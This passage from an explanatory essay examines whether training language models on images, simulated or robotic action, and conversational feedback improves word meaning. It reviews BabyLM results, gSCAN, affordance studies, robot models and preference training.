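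With little data, the networks trained on pictures and single words were better than the text-only ones at judging how related two words are and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the largest amount tested, the text-only networks had caught up with or overtaken them. The picture-trained networks did worse than the text-only ones on other tests, such as telling synonyms from opposites or nouns from verbs. They were hardly better at sorting words into parts of speech than a network that had learned only how common each word was.

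Training on pictures and whole captions together helped little, though one would expect it to work best. The matching method did much worse with whole captions than with single words. The prediction method did about as well as text alone, and its ratings of which words are related were almost the same as the text-only network's, so it seems to have learned words mainly from the other words in the captions. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that pictures and text compete in current methods. Flamingo, a third design for combining the two, did no better.

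The networks learned different things from pictures and text. Those trained with pictures were more humanlike on concrete words than on abstract ones, and they were worse on verbs than the text-only networks, as one would expect from still images. They also judged colour words oddly. People probably relate "red" and "blue" because both are colours, but a network that learns from pictures is more affected by how different they look.

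These results leave open whether pictures can improve word meanings, because the networks had only still images and a few ways of using them. The vision network was also frozen in most of the experiments, and letting it keep learning improved the results, at least with smaller amounts of data. The text-only networks also had an advantage because captions contain unusually many words for visible things. Pictures might help more when a network is trained only on text with fewer such words, such as legal contracts.

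An earlier study, *Language with Vision* (2022), reported more encouraging results, with significant improvements on word similarity tests even when the word embeddings came from small collections of text. It built the embeddings from text first, then used a separate model to add visual information. This may avoid the competition, because the network doesn't have to learn from both sources at once.

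The newer head-camera data fit the less optimistic picture. Frank and colleagues compared their best network's judgments of which nouns are related with adults' judgments and found a correlation of 0.31. A word2vec program trained on the same speech, without video, reached 0.45. The visual network's judgments still partly matched adults' after the researchers controlled for what word2vec could explain, so the video added something that the speech alone did not. Utterances about things out of view didn't help the network with naming, but they did make its word relations more like people's. Likewise, when Vong and Lake trained their network to predict words as well as match them with frames, it got no better at naming.

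### Do pictures reduce the amount of language needed?

Zhuang and colleagues found that a network trained with pictures needed less text to learn words. This was true only when each word was presented by itself, and only with amounts of text that they call small even by the standards of human learning.

More researchers have taken up the question through BabyLM, a competition to train a language model on no more than 100 million words, because a child hears fewer than that by the age of 13. In 2024 the organisers added a multimodal track, in which models could also learn from any number of images while keeping to the same text limit. They supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions with their images. Models in this track took the same text tests as the others, and some tests on pictures.

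Only three teams entered the track, with eight models, and none beat the models that the organisers had provided as a starting point, so nobody won. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, give these scores for models with the 100-million-word limit:

| | Text tests | World knowledge (guessing: 50%) | Picture tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, the text-only winner | 75.7 | 58.4 | – |
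| Organisers' best text-only model | 64.8 | 51.9 | – |
| Organisers' best model with images | 65.2 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Best entry with images | 61.3 | 52.2 | 52.6 |

The world-knowledge test is the most relevant because it covers things like physical properties, which one might expect pictures to teach. Nearly all the models, including those trained with images, did little better than guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts that use only the text or only the image, and that any efficiency gained from pictures may disappear with more training.

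The BabyLM Challenge's organisers reused their starting models in 2025 because nobody had beaten them. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entries beat the organisers' models in the track limited to 10 million words and in a new track for learning from a teacher model's feedback, but not in the multimodal track. The organisers concluded that multimodal models "remain difficult to train", perhaps because of the track's design.

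*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, a 2025 entry, reports that its models outperformed earlier BabyLM baselines, though the organisers say that no multimodal entry beat their baselines. The two statements may refer to different baselines or different sets of tests. Both the paper and the organisers report that learning from pictures has a drawback. In the paper, multimodal models did worse than text-only ones on tests of grammar, and averaging the weights of a multimodal model with those of a text-only model helped to narrow this gap.

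The organisers dropped the separate track for 2026 because it had attracted too few entries and none had beaten the baselines (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Researchers may still train on pictures, but their models now compete with text-only ones on text-only tests. This is a stricter test of whether pictures reduce the amount of language a model needs, because captions count towards the word limit and must therefore help the model more than the ordinary text they replace.

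The competition's two years without a successful multimodal model are weaker evidence against pictures than they seem, because few teams tried and a model trained on the organisers' multimodal set got only half as much ordinary English as the text-only models. The results do show that adding captioned photographs is not an easy way to match a child's efficiency.

Children's progress also follows a different course from the networks'. Frank and colleagues compared their networks with parents' reports of the words their children knew. At one year old, children recognise few of the nouns in the test, although they have already had more hours of experience than the networks trained on. Their vocabulary then grows very fast in the second year, whereas the networks begin to learn from a small amount of data and improve much more gradually after that. The comparison is rough, because the networks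 went over the same recordings many times and in random order. But if children learned only by connecting words with sights, we would expect their progress to look more like the networks'. Frank and colleagues suggest that children speed up because their memory, attention and vision mature, and because they get better at working out what other people mean.

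## What acting in a world adds

Sam could pick up a ball and throw it, while the network that learned from his head camera could only process the recordings. Bisk and colleagues thought that some word meanings depend on being able to act. McClelland and colleagues expected action to help with new combinations of words, and their main evidence came from an agent in a simulated room.

### An agent told to lift a helicopter

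Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained this agent by trial and error. At each step it received a picture of what was in front of it and an instruction such as "lift a helicopter", then chose one of 26 actions, including walking, turning its head, and gripping and rotating things. It earned a reward only if it held the helicopter more than half a metre up for two seconds. If it lifted the wrong object, the attempt ended with no reward.

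The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would learn "lift" and "put" as actions it could apply to any object, or only a separate routine for each one. According to McClelland and colleagues, it learned to follow instructions involving 50 objects, and some instructions took up to 70 steps to carry out. In one test, it learned to lift 20 objects but practised placing only 10 of them. When told to place the other 10, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. In a similar test, it learned to find a set of objects but to lift only some of them, and then lifted the rest almost perfectly.

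This is a real success at combining words, though the simulator made it easier. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the agent lifted a pencil in the same way as a helicopter, because an object's shape didn't affect how the agent had to grip it. A real hand has to move quite differently to lift a pencil, a cat and a full bowl of soup.

To find out why the agent generalised so well, they compared it with learners in simpler settings. These are the scores on combinations that the learners had not practised:

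| Test | Learner | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Placing objects on a bed | Agent in a grid world, seeing everything from above | 40% |
| | Agent in a grid world, with a view centred on itself | 60% |
| | Agent in the 3D room | 63% |
| Finding an object by colour and shape | Network given one still image | 80% |
| | Agent moving around a 3D room | 100% |

The placing scores are lower than in the earlier test, probably because these agents practised placing only three objects. The agent in the 3D room scores much higher than the one in the grid, but most of the gap closes when the grid agent gets a view that moves with it. Hill and colleagues think this view helps because it keeps the agent at the same point in its picture, so it can reuse what it learned in one part of the room when it is in another. All three agents acted and saw the results, so the comparison shows that point of view matters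 but can't show whether acting does.

The comparison with still images comes closer. Both learners had nearly the same network and the same instructions, such as "find a red ball". One received a single picture of two objects and answered "left" or "right", while the other, an agent, walked up to an object and bumped into it. But the agent also saw each object from many distances and angles, and the researchers suggest that these views worked like extra training data. Separating the two explanations would require a third learner that received the agent's stream of pictures without controlling it, just as the network trained on Sam's recordings had no control over what it saw. The experiment had no such learner, so it is good evidence that varied views help but weaker evidence that acting does.

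Hill and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed language to generalise. In a grid containing two kinds of object, it had to collect every object of the right kind. One version of the agent was told the name of the right kind, and another had to find it by trial and error. With enough training, the version without language generalised to new combinations of colour and shape almost as well, counting only the attempts where its first pick was right. The agent may therefore have learned from the objects themselves that colour and shape are separable, as McClelland and colleagues would expect.

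### Trouble with "not"

Lake and Murphy accepted these successes but thought the failures were more revealing. One involved the word "not". The agent faced two objects, and when told to find something that was "not a box", it had to go to the object that wasn't a box. It learned this easily for the objects it practised with. Hill and colleagues then tested it on objects whose names it had learned, but never in instructions containing "not". Guessing would be right half the time on this test.

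After practising "not" with 6 objects, the agent was right 40% of the time, so it usually went to the object it should have avoided. It was right 60% of the time after 40 objects and 78% after 100. The researchers suspect that with few objects, the agent learned "not a box" as a name for the other things it had practised with. Lake and Murphy report that in a grid world, the agent was right less than 50% of the time after practising with 20 objects. They concluded that the agent's "not" depended too much on the particular objects it had practised with.

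That is a fair description of the agent, but the way it processed images may be part of the cause. *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 follow-up study, reports that agents could apply logical words like "not" to new cases after as few examples as they needed for positive instructions, and that the design of the vision network was a key factor. "Not" is also an odd word for testing what a body contributes, because it doesn't refer to anything in particular that an agent could see or grip.

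### The unreachable southwest

The other failure that Lake and Murphy stressed comes from gSCAN, a test that Lake helped create. In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) trained a network on more than 300,000 examples. Each one paired a command, such as "walk to the red small circle", with a small grid of coloured shapes and the correct sequence of actions. The tests used kinds of examples that had been left out of training. In one, the target lay southwest of the agent.

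These commands don't contain the word "southwest", so the network had to infer that "walk to the square" now required a new route. If the agent starts facing east, the expected answer is to turn left twice, walk west, turn left again and walk south. The network's training had included going west and going south, but it never got the whole route right. It often walked the right distance either west or south and left out the other direction.

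Later networks solved most of gSCAN but not this part. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer with attention in both directions between the words and the grid. The system in *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) makes up similar commands for the same grid before acting, works out the actions for each, and uses these as worked examples for the real command.

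| What was new in the test | Original network | Transformer | With made-up examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares as targets | 24% | 99% | 98% |
| Calling a circle "small" that had only been the larger one | 35% | 99% | 99% |
| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 23% | 22% | 80% |
| Target to the southwest | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Spilsbury and colleagues' transformer scored only 50% on the southwest test, even with examples chosen using advance information about which ones would help. Another transformer, in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (2022), also failed this test.

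Qiu and colleagues found that when their agent was told to pull something while spinning, it finished in the right place 88% of the time, although only 22% of its action sequences were entirely correct. It had usually identified the object but then handled it incorrectly. On the southwest test, it reached the right column or the right row about four times in five, but never both. Its attention patterns suggested that here too it could often locate the target but had difficulty producing an unfamiliar sequence of movements.

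They also wrote new commands that used direction to describe the target, such as going to a blue square that is southwest of a red circle. The networks had trained on "south", "west" and "southeast" but not "southwest". The original type of network still got 82% right, while their own transformer got 50%. So the same type of network that could not walk southwest without practice could often work out which object "southwest" described. This weakens gSCAN as evidence about word meaning, at least for nouns and descriptions. It remains better evidence about verbs, since someone who can walk only along familiar routes has arguably not learned all of "walk to".

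It is even weaker evidence about what acting teaches, because the networks never acted in the relevant sense. They copied correct sequences and wrote out each full answer before anything moved. A learner that could look again after walking west would have found the target due south, a direction it had practised. A grid like this also fails Bisk and colleagues' test for embodiment.

Text-trained models have done well on gSCAN's predecessor, SCAN, which asks a program to turn commands like "jump twice" into a list of actions but has no world to act in. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-3 scored 16.7% on a hard part of SCAN with an ordinary prompt and 99.7% with a better one. Following changes in a world is harder. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gives language models a grid, a set of rules and a list of events in words, and asks for the complete final grid.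 The six models tested became much less accurate as the lists got longer, though some still got many of the individual changes right. Like the gSCAN networks, these models had to predict every step without seeing any of the results.

### Fanning the flames with a map

Some tests of action don't require an agent. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object lets someone do, such as sit on a chair. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, turned this idea into a test of whether a theory of meaning can handle unfamiliar uses of objects. *Embodied Language Grounding with 3D Visual Feature Representations* (2019) gives one of their comparisons, in which a man protects his face from the wind with either a newspaper or a matchbox.

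Neither object is normally used to block wind, so readers can't rely on having often come across either one in that role. They have to consider how big and stiff a newspaper is, and what wind does. In three experiments, people found such distinctions very easy, but methods that built word meanings by counting which words occur together could not make them. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that systems of ungrounded symbols cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of new situations. Glenberg, who later tested GPT-3 with the paper map and the stone, thinks people succeed by simulating the action.

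Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. Only GPT-3 was sensitive to whether the object could do the job, and they calculated that GPT-3 accounted for a third of the effect this had on people's judgments. According to *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, Glenberg and Cameron Jones hoped to find out next how GPT-3 succeeded when it did.

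GPT-3 showed only a third of the human effect, which is a poor score, but any effect counts against the claim that symbols without grounding cannot, even in principle, capture new uses. The effect may partly reflect descriptions of these uses in GPT-3's training text. *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019) had concluded from more than 200,000 human judgments that models of that period learned only the associations that people write down. This explanation is harder to apply to later models, which correctly answer over 90% of questions about unusual ways of doing practical things, although many of them were also trained on images.

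Newer models still have a related weakness. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. But predictions are a harsh test, as they were with GPT-2 and the dirty bowls. A model may give the matchbox sentence too high a probability even if it answers correctly when someone asks whether a matchbox would keep the wind off.

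Interaction can teach affordances without text. *Pretraining on Interactions for Learning Grounded Affordance Representations* (2022) describes a model that learned them in a simulated 3D space by connecting the forces on an object with how it then moved. Unlike much earlier work, it didn't need objects labelled with their uses. Text and interaction probably cover different things, since people write a great deal about what brooms are for but very little about how a broom tips over when you let go of it.

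### Robots that start from language models

Most developers of general-purpose robots now start with a model already trained on text and images. Google's PaLM-E (2023) turns camera images and readings from a robot into embeddings, combines them with the words of an instruction and generates a plan that other programs carry out. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced a few months later, outputs movements directly as strings of numbers, much as it outputs words. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, followed the same general approach.

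These systems can use knowledge from language to act. RT-2, which controls a robot arm, passed a kind of affordance test when it worked out that a rock could serve as an improvised hammer. Its robot training didn't teach it about improvised hammers, so it must have learned this mostly from the web. PaLM-E also did better on robot tasks when its training included ordinary images and text.

The clearest effect of robot training on language ability was damage. After training on images and robot data, the smallest version of PaLM-E, with 12 billion parameters, lost 87.3% of its performance at generating language. The largest, with 562 billion, lost only 3.9%. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that training a new component to control movement could degrade what the underlying model had learned from the web. The company prevented this by stopping that component's errors from changing the older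 weights. Robot training can also teach a model to neglect words, as it did with Xie and Alanwar's simulated robot.

Experience with a robot could still improve a model's grasp of what words mean. Developers want robots that work, so they measure whether the arm picks up the right cup and whether the model keeps its language ability. They have much less reason to check whether the model now understands the word "cup" better.

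### Does simulated experience improve the words?

In *Language Models Meet World Models*, Xiang, Tao and colleagues (2023) gave four text-trained models, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, further training on experience from VirtualHome, a simulated household. Some of the experience came from a search program that looked for ways to complete chores such as setting the table, earning 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved and losing 0.1 for each step. The rest came from simulated people who wandered around moving things at random while the researchers recorded where everything went.

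They turned these records into sentences and trained the models on four exercises: planning a chore, naming a chore from its steps, counting the objects in a place, and following an object from room to room. Then they tested the models on 11 tasks of their own. These four are the most useful for comparing practised skills with knowledge of what things are for (scores are out of 100):

| Task | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | LLaMA before | LLaMA after |
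|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an object between rooms | 33.9 | 98.7 | 38.8 | 97.0 |
| Counting objects in a place | 30.4 | 67.0 | 29.4 | 79.4 |
| Choosing an object relevant to a chore | 77.8 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 |
| Choosing an object irrelevant to a chore | 35.2 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 30.3 |

The models improved most at skills they had practised. Questions about which objects are relevant to a task, such as making coffee, come closer to testing word meaning, and all four models gained between 2 and 8 points on them. If the models had learned more about what a coffee maker is for, they should also have become better at identifying objects that are irrelevant to making coffee. The two smaller models improved slightly at this, but both larger ones got worse. ChatGPT, which had no training in the household, scored 87.7.

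Xiang and colleagues also left out one exercise at a time when training their smallest model. Without the planning exercise, its planning score was 14.5, compared with 49.7 with all four exercises and 21.3 before any household training. Practice at counting and keeping track of objects apparently taught it nothing about planning a task such as laying a table. Counting was an exception. The model counted slightly better without the counting exercise, and they suggest it may have learned the skill from the other exercises. Overall, the experience seems to have taught particular skills more than it improved the model's understanding of household words.

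Calling this embodied experience is also questionable, because the language models did not act in the simulator themselves. They were trained on records of what other programs did there. These records contained many statements that people rarely bother to write, such as "Tom put a cup on the table." The simulator therefore made up for reporting bias, and the study may be better evidence for the value of more explicit text than for the value of action. Separating the two would require comparing a model that acts for itself with one trained only on the first model's record.

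Even this gentle form of training could damage the models. When the researchers trained GPT-J without any protection, its score on choosing relevant objects fell from 77.8 to 51.3. They prevented this mainly by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the new exercises + λ Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

θᵢ\* is the old value of weight *i* and θᵢ is its new value. *F*ᵢ measures how much the model's predictions of its original text depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and training moves two weights by 0.2 each. If *F* is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, moving the first adds 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 to the loss, while moving the second adds only 0.004. Training will therefore tend to add the new skills by changing weights that the old skills hardly depend on.

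They combined this with a method that limits training to a small set of added changes, but the models still became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, rose from 3.44 to 3.54 for GPT-J and from 4.08 to 4.36 for another of the models. Children don't normally get worse at reading when they learn a practical task such as setting the table.

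### Puppets

Some researchers would not expect any of these systems to learn what words mean. In *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model cannot get meaning from moving a robot's body like a puppet, or from matching words with pictures. If someone showed you an Aramaic word and then the thing it names, and you had never come across such a thing, they argue that it would be just one more symbol to you. They think an object can mean something only to a learner that has a social life and a history of dealing with the world through its own body, in which past experience shapes what it expects next.

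The Aramaic example is less convincing than it seems. Someone who sees an unfamiliar tool can still recognise and name the next one, which they couldn't do if they had only been given another unfamiliar word. People also know words for movements they have never made, although they have experience of moving in other ways.

Incao and colleagues are more persuasive about knowledge of physical properties. A robot could learn about a metal box from its weight, temperature, texture and the sound it makes when tapped, while a system with only a camera would miss most of this. Text may be a poor source of information about such properties, as it seems to be for movement. A robot with a sense of touch might well learn "heavy" better than a model that has only read about it, and researchers could test that.

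They also point out that a humanoid robot and a four-legged one would need very different movements to open the same door, and they take this as a reason to pay more attention to how a robot's body shapes what it does. The example also suggests a limit on how much of a word's meaning can lie in movement. If the movements were part of what "open" means, the word would mean something different for each robot, yet either could follow the same instruction.

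## What conversation and feedback add

A robot can learn what it means to open a door by opening one, but insults and apologies affect people. Bisk and colleagues thought a learner has to use such words on someone and see what happens, so they made social experience the widest of their World Scopes.

### Trying out "lame"

In another version of their paper, Bisk and colleagues have the toddler try out "You're so lame!" instead of "I hate you." They argue there that the most basic part of what "lame" means shows only in the word's effect on the world, and that a learner has to experiment to discover that effect.

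A network that learns by prediction can't run this experiment. Suppose a story contains the line "You're so lame," and in the next line Anna bursts into tears. If the network predicts "funny" instead of "lame", training corrects the prediction, but the next line stays the same. A toddler who says "funny" instead of "lame" gets a different reaction from Anna and can learn from it.

The network also reads about Anna's tears, but one advantage of the toddler's experimenting is that it separates a word's effect from the circumstances in which people use it. Suppose someone cries in 60% of the scenes where a character says "lame". The word looks hurtful, but perhaps characters mostly say it during quarrels, and 60% of quarrels end in tears whether or not anyone says it. A toddler who says it at breakfast can see what it does without a quarrel. A careful reader could look for scenes where someone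 says it outside a quarrel, and a large enough collection of text will have some. So experimenting is probably a quicker way to learn what a word does, but reading can teach it too.

The advantage of conversation is greater when the effect of a remark depends on who is listening. Bisk and colleagues point out that "Don't be a fool!" may seem playful to most people but hurt someone who once struggled at school. A reader can learn that such people exist, but not whether a particular listener is one of them.

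### Learning words with and without a teacher

The most direct comparison is in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024). The student, a small network with random initial weights, received the first five tokens of a sentence and tried to finish it. The teacher, the same kind of network after ordinary training on text, finished the same sentence as a demonstration.

A third network scored both versions by their apparent age. It had learned to estimate how many training steps a typical model has had when it writes in a given way. If the student is at step *n* and its sentence looks like the work of a model at step *m*, the reward is

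reward = log(*m* / *n*).

A student that writes at step 500 as models usually do at step 5,000 scores log 10, or about 2.3. If it still writes that way at step 50,000, it scores −2.3. Training then makes the higher-scoring sentences more probable, whether the student or the teacher wrote them. The student took one of these training steps after every three steps of ordinary prediction.

Ma and colleagues compared this student with three others. They measured how many steps each one took before its surprisal at a set of test words had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. These are the approximate results for students trained on the BabyLM text:

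| What the student learned from | Common words | Words children learn early |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 870 steps | 850 steps |
| Text and its own scored attempts | 790 | 720 |
| Text and the teacher's demonstrations | 400 | 300 |
| Text, attempts and demonstrations | 130 | 130 |

The student with both demonstrations and its own attempts got halfway almost seven times as fast as the text-only student. Attempts helped a lot when the student also had demonstrations. Without demonstrations they did little, and on a second collection of text they slightly slowed the student down. That result fits poorly with the toddler example, since a toddler who says "lame" gets a reaction but no demonstration of what to say instead.

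Feedback made learning faster, but the text-only student had caught up by the end of training. It had about the same vocabulary and did equally well on tests of language understanding.

Some of the extra speed may have come from what the teacher and the scoring network had already learned from text. When the researchers kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly. On one set, it needed about 1,260 steps to get halfway, compared with 1,050 for a text-only student. So the method sped up learning of the words the teacher used but did not make the student better at learning words in general.

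The researchers also found that the more often a student had used a verb or a word like "if" in its attempts, the lower its surprisal at that word, even allowing for how often the word appeared in the text. For nouns, frequency in the text mattered more, and the researchers suggest that concrete nouns need a connection with things outside language. But a student also uses a word more once it has learned it, so the causation could run the other way.

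An older study, *Effects of Meaning-Preserving Corrections on Language Learning*, had similar results with a much simpler learner and limited parts of ten languages. In several cases, the learner needed significantly fewer exchanges when its teacher corrected it. It didn't treat corrections differently from anything else the teacher said, so the corrections seem to have worked as well-chosen examples.

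None of this tests Bisk and colleagues' claim very closely. Surprisal measures how well a student model predicts a word, and the reward in the 2024 experiment depended on how mature a sentence sounded. The student didn't interact with anyone whose feelings it could hurt or who needed a question answered.

### The BabyLM interaction track

In 2025 the BabyLM competition, in which models learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters, added a track for learning from a teacher. Charpentier and colleagues explain that a student model could take in up to 100 million words, including anything the teacher wrote, and could write up to 100 million of its own. The teacher could be a much larger model, but the student couldn't copy the teacher's internal workings or its probabilities for each word.

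The organisers provided a starting model that learned from corrections. It read half of a passage and wrote a continuation, which a teacher with 8 billion parameters revised for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected passage, and afterwards on preferring the teacher's version to its own. The winning entry used scores instead of corrections. Both used the same type of network as GPT-2, so the fairest comparison is with a GPT-2 network that the organisers trained on text alone:

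| | Language tasks | Similarity to people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 network, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 network with corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2 network with scores (the winner) | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Best text-only model (GPT-BERT) | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The similarity measure includes, for example, whether the same words are hard for a model and for human readers. Feedback seems to have slightly raised scores on this measure and slightly lowered them on the language tasks. The organisers concluded that interaction was not yet as effective as training on text alone. That is true of the best models, but GPT-BERT leads because of its different design and training method, and the differences between the three GPT-2 networks are small. Gul and colleagues report that the organisers dropped the separate track for 2026 because it had too few entries and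 none had beaten the text-only track.

*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry. After ordinary training, the student model wrote 331,200 stories, all beginning "Let me tell you a long, magical tale." A teacher model gave each story up to three points for readability, coherence and creativity, and the student also earned a bonus for length. After this practice, a student that had read 90 million words scored higher than one that had read 500 million words without it. The researchers say the practice, which added only a million words to the student's input, helped as much as reading another 410 million words.

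That figure covers only storytelling, and the teacher that awarded points during practice also judged the result. The million words don't include the student's own stories. A student that had read only 20 million words learned to write longer stories, but the stories scored close to zero, so feedback was no use until the student could already write a little. On the competition's other tests, the most experienced student improved from 30.3% to 33.1% at tracking which objects were in which box. Most other scores, including world knowledge, barely changed.

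Holding a longer conversation with such small models was difficult. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) reports that student models from earlier competitions often failed to answer what the teacher had said. According to Gul and colleagues, some students also produced toxic remarks and hate speech, which made it hard to keep a conversation going. A parent might have let a child see the effect of such words, but the organisers removed the offensive sentences from the training text.

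### Rewards for being understood

A better test of the claim would reward a learner for getting its meaning across. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. A speaker model summarised a passage, and a listener model answered a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker received a reward if the listener answered correctly. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the speaker's behaviour changed but its scores on language tests did not improve.

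Padovani and colleagues trained a small model on 10 million words of real conversations between children and their caregivers. They tested whether it gave a higher probability to the child's actual reply than to a random reply of the same length. It did so 64.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an ordinary small model and 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tried two kinds of feedback. In the first, the model trained on fixed pairs of real and random replies and learned to prefer the real ones. Its score rose to 68.4%. In the second, the model wrote its own replies and received a reward for each, based for example on how closely the reply matched one from a larger model playing a child. With the four rewards they tried, scores fell to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Only the second kind is interaction, because the model's own words affected what happened next, and it made the model slightly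 worse. Neither kind improved the model's grammar or its knowledge of the world, which stayed at the level of guessing.

These failures show that adding a reward for communication isn't enough to reproduce whatever children get from talking to people. They don't rule out learning word meaning through interaction, because the models were small and the rewards were only a rough proxy for being understood.

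### Agents that agree on what to call things

The teachers in these experiments already knew the language, but in *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) studied how a group of artificial agents might settle on new words. The agents all saw pictures through the same image network, with fixed weights, and learned words Lewis Carroll made up, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". The simplest kind of agent averaged the embeddings of the pictures shown for each word, then gave a new picture the word with the nearest average. After five examples per word, one such agent named 59 of 60 new pictures correctly.

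Vera also made words cover two kinds of thing at once. With three words to choose from, guessing would be right a third of the time:

| What each word covered | Correct |
|---|---|
| One kind of thing | 94% |
| Two kinds that look alike | 85% |
| Two kinds that look somewhat different | 65% |
| Two kinds that look very different | 53% |

In another test with 100 pairs of categories, words were easier to learn when the two categories in a pair were visually similar, as measured by the image network. Whether the two were related in meaning made no significant difference.

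To study agreement, Vera gave several agents different examples of the same words and had them name the same pictures over several rounds. When at least 70% of the agents used the same word for a picture, that word became the group's choice, and the agents received it as feedback. With this feedback, all the agents agreed on 97.8% of the pictures, compared with 93.3% without it. The group's choice was right for every new picture with feedback and 98.3% of the time without it.

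The agents needed little discussion because they all had the same vision system. Feedback didn't noticeably bring their internal representations closer together. In a version where each agent could adjust its representations, these ended up further apart after real feedback than after random feedback.

Vera acknowledges that the group without feedback did too well to leave much room for improvement, and suggests repeating the experiment with words that cover dissimilar things. That experiment would be more informative, because people most need to agree on how to use a word when looking at the world doesn't settle it. For example, two people with good eyesight will probably group frogs together without talking, but they could disagree for years about what is lame.

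### How assistants learn from people's choices

Today's assistants have far more experience of feedback than any of these small models. In the standard form of preference training, the developer uses people's choices between pairs of replies to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. The scores have to fit the choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

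The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Ma and colleagues explain that developers normally add a penalty to stop the assistant from moving too far from how it wrote before.

Suppose 70 out of 100 judges prefer a reply that teases the user with "Don't be a fool!", and 30 prefer a plain one. To fit these choices, the teasing reply's score must be about 0.85 higher, since log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. The score can't show that the 30 were people who would have been hurt. Training can then exaggerate the majority's view. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each reply's old probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reply's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the two replies were equally likely initially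 and β is 0.1, the assistant should favour the teasing reply by almost 5,000 to 1. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the reward model information about the user, but only if someone has collected it.

Many assistants also train by trial and error on tasks where a program can check the result, either by marking the model's answer or by running its code. The program doesn't assess how the model worded its response.

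Researchers have begun to turn such tasks into conversations. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher guides a student over several turns, using information the student lacks. Leading models struggled to use corrections on hard reasoning problems, and the paper treats learning from corrections as a separate skill that developers can train.

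### Is this social experience?

In another version of Bisk and colleagues' test about replacing people with pre-programmed agents, a learner has reached World Scope 5 only if its goals require cooperating with a human. Training on checkable tasks fails both versions because a program does all the checking. Even when the training includes a teacher, that teacher can be another program.

Preference training is harder to classify. People choose which replies they prefer, but a reward model has usually replaced them by the time the assistant learns from its own replies. Under a literal reading of the test, this isn't social. One could reply that the reward model isn't pre-programmed in the intended sense, because nobody could have written it by hand and its scores are based on people's reactions. It is somewhat like a recording of those reactions, but it can also score sentences no judge has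 read.

The test also becomes harder to pass as programs get better at imitating people. If a program could one day play a child's aunt convincingly enough to teach the child the same words, the real aunt would be replaceable, and the child's conversations with her would no longer count. Bisk and colleagues can't have meant that. It seems better to ask what the feedback contains than whether a program could have supplied it.

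The best argument for calling preference training social is that people's responses to a model's words change how it uses them. If knowing what "sorry" means is largely knowing when to say it, a model learns something about the word's meaning when training on people's choices between responses leads it to apologise for a mistake but not for the weather. This training can even help determine what the model's words are about, on the account that reference depends on what a model's states are for.

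However, the feedback contains very little information, at most one bit for each choice between two replies. A toddler who says "lame" sees a face fall, hears an answer and may not get invited to the next game. Judges also often compare replies written for someone else, so they report how a remark strikes them as onlookers. Collecting more choices partly answers this objection, since a million of them add up to a lot of information. That may be enough for words that affect nearly everyone in the same way, such as "thanks", but it is much less useful for "Don't be a fool!", because people react to it differently and the average reaction is the wrong thing to learn.

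Critics also object that the model has no lasting relationships. Bisk and colleagues thought that World Scope 5 required an agent that persists over time, with its own history and enough of an identity for people to give it social standing. Incao and colleagues, who also think that meaning requires a personal history, add that emotionally charged events influence especially strongly how a person interprets what comes later. An assistant's saved notes may record a quarrel with a user, but the people whose judgments shaped its weights mostly had no lasting relationship with it.

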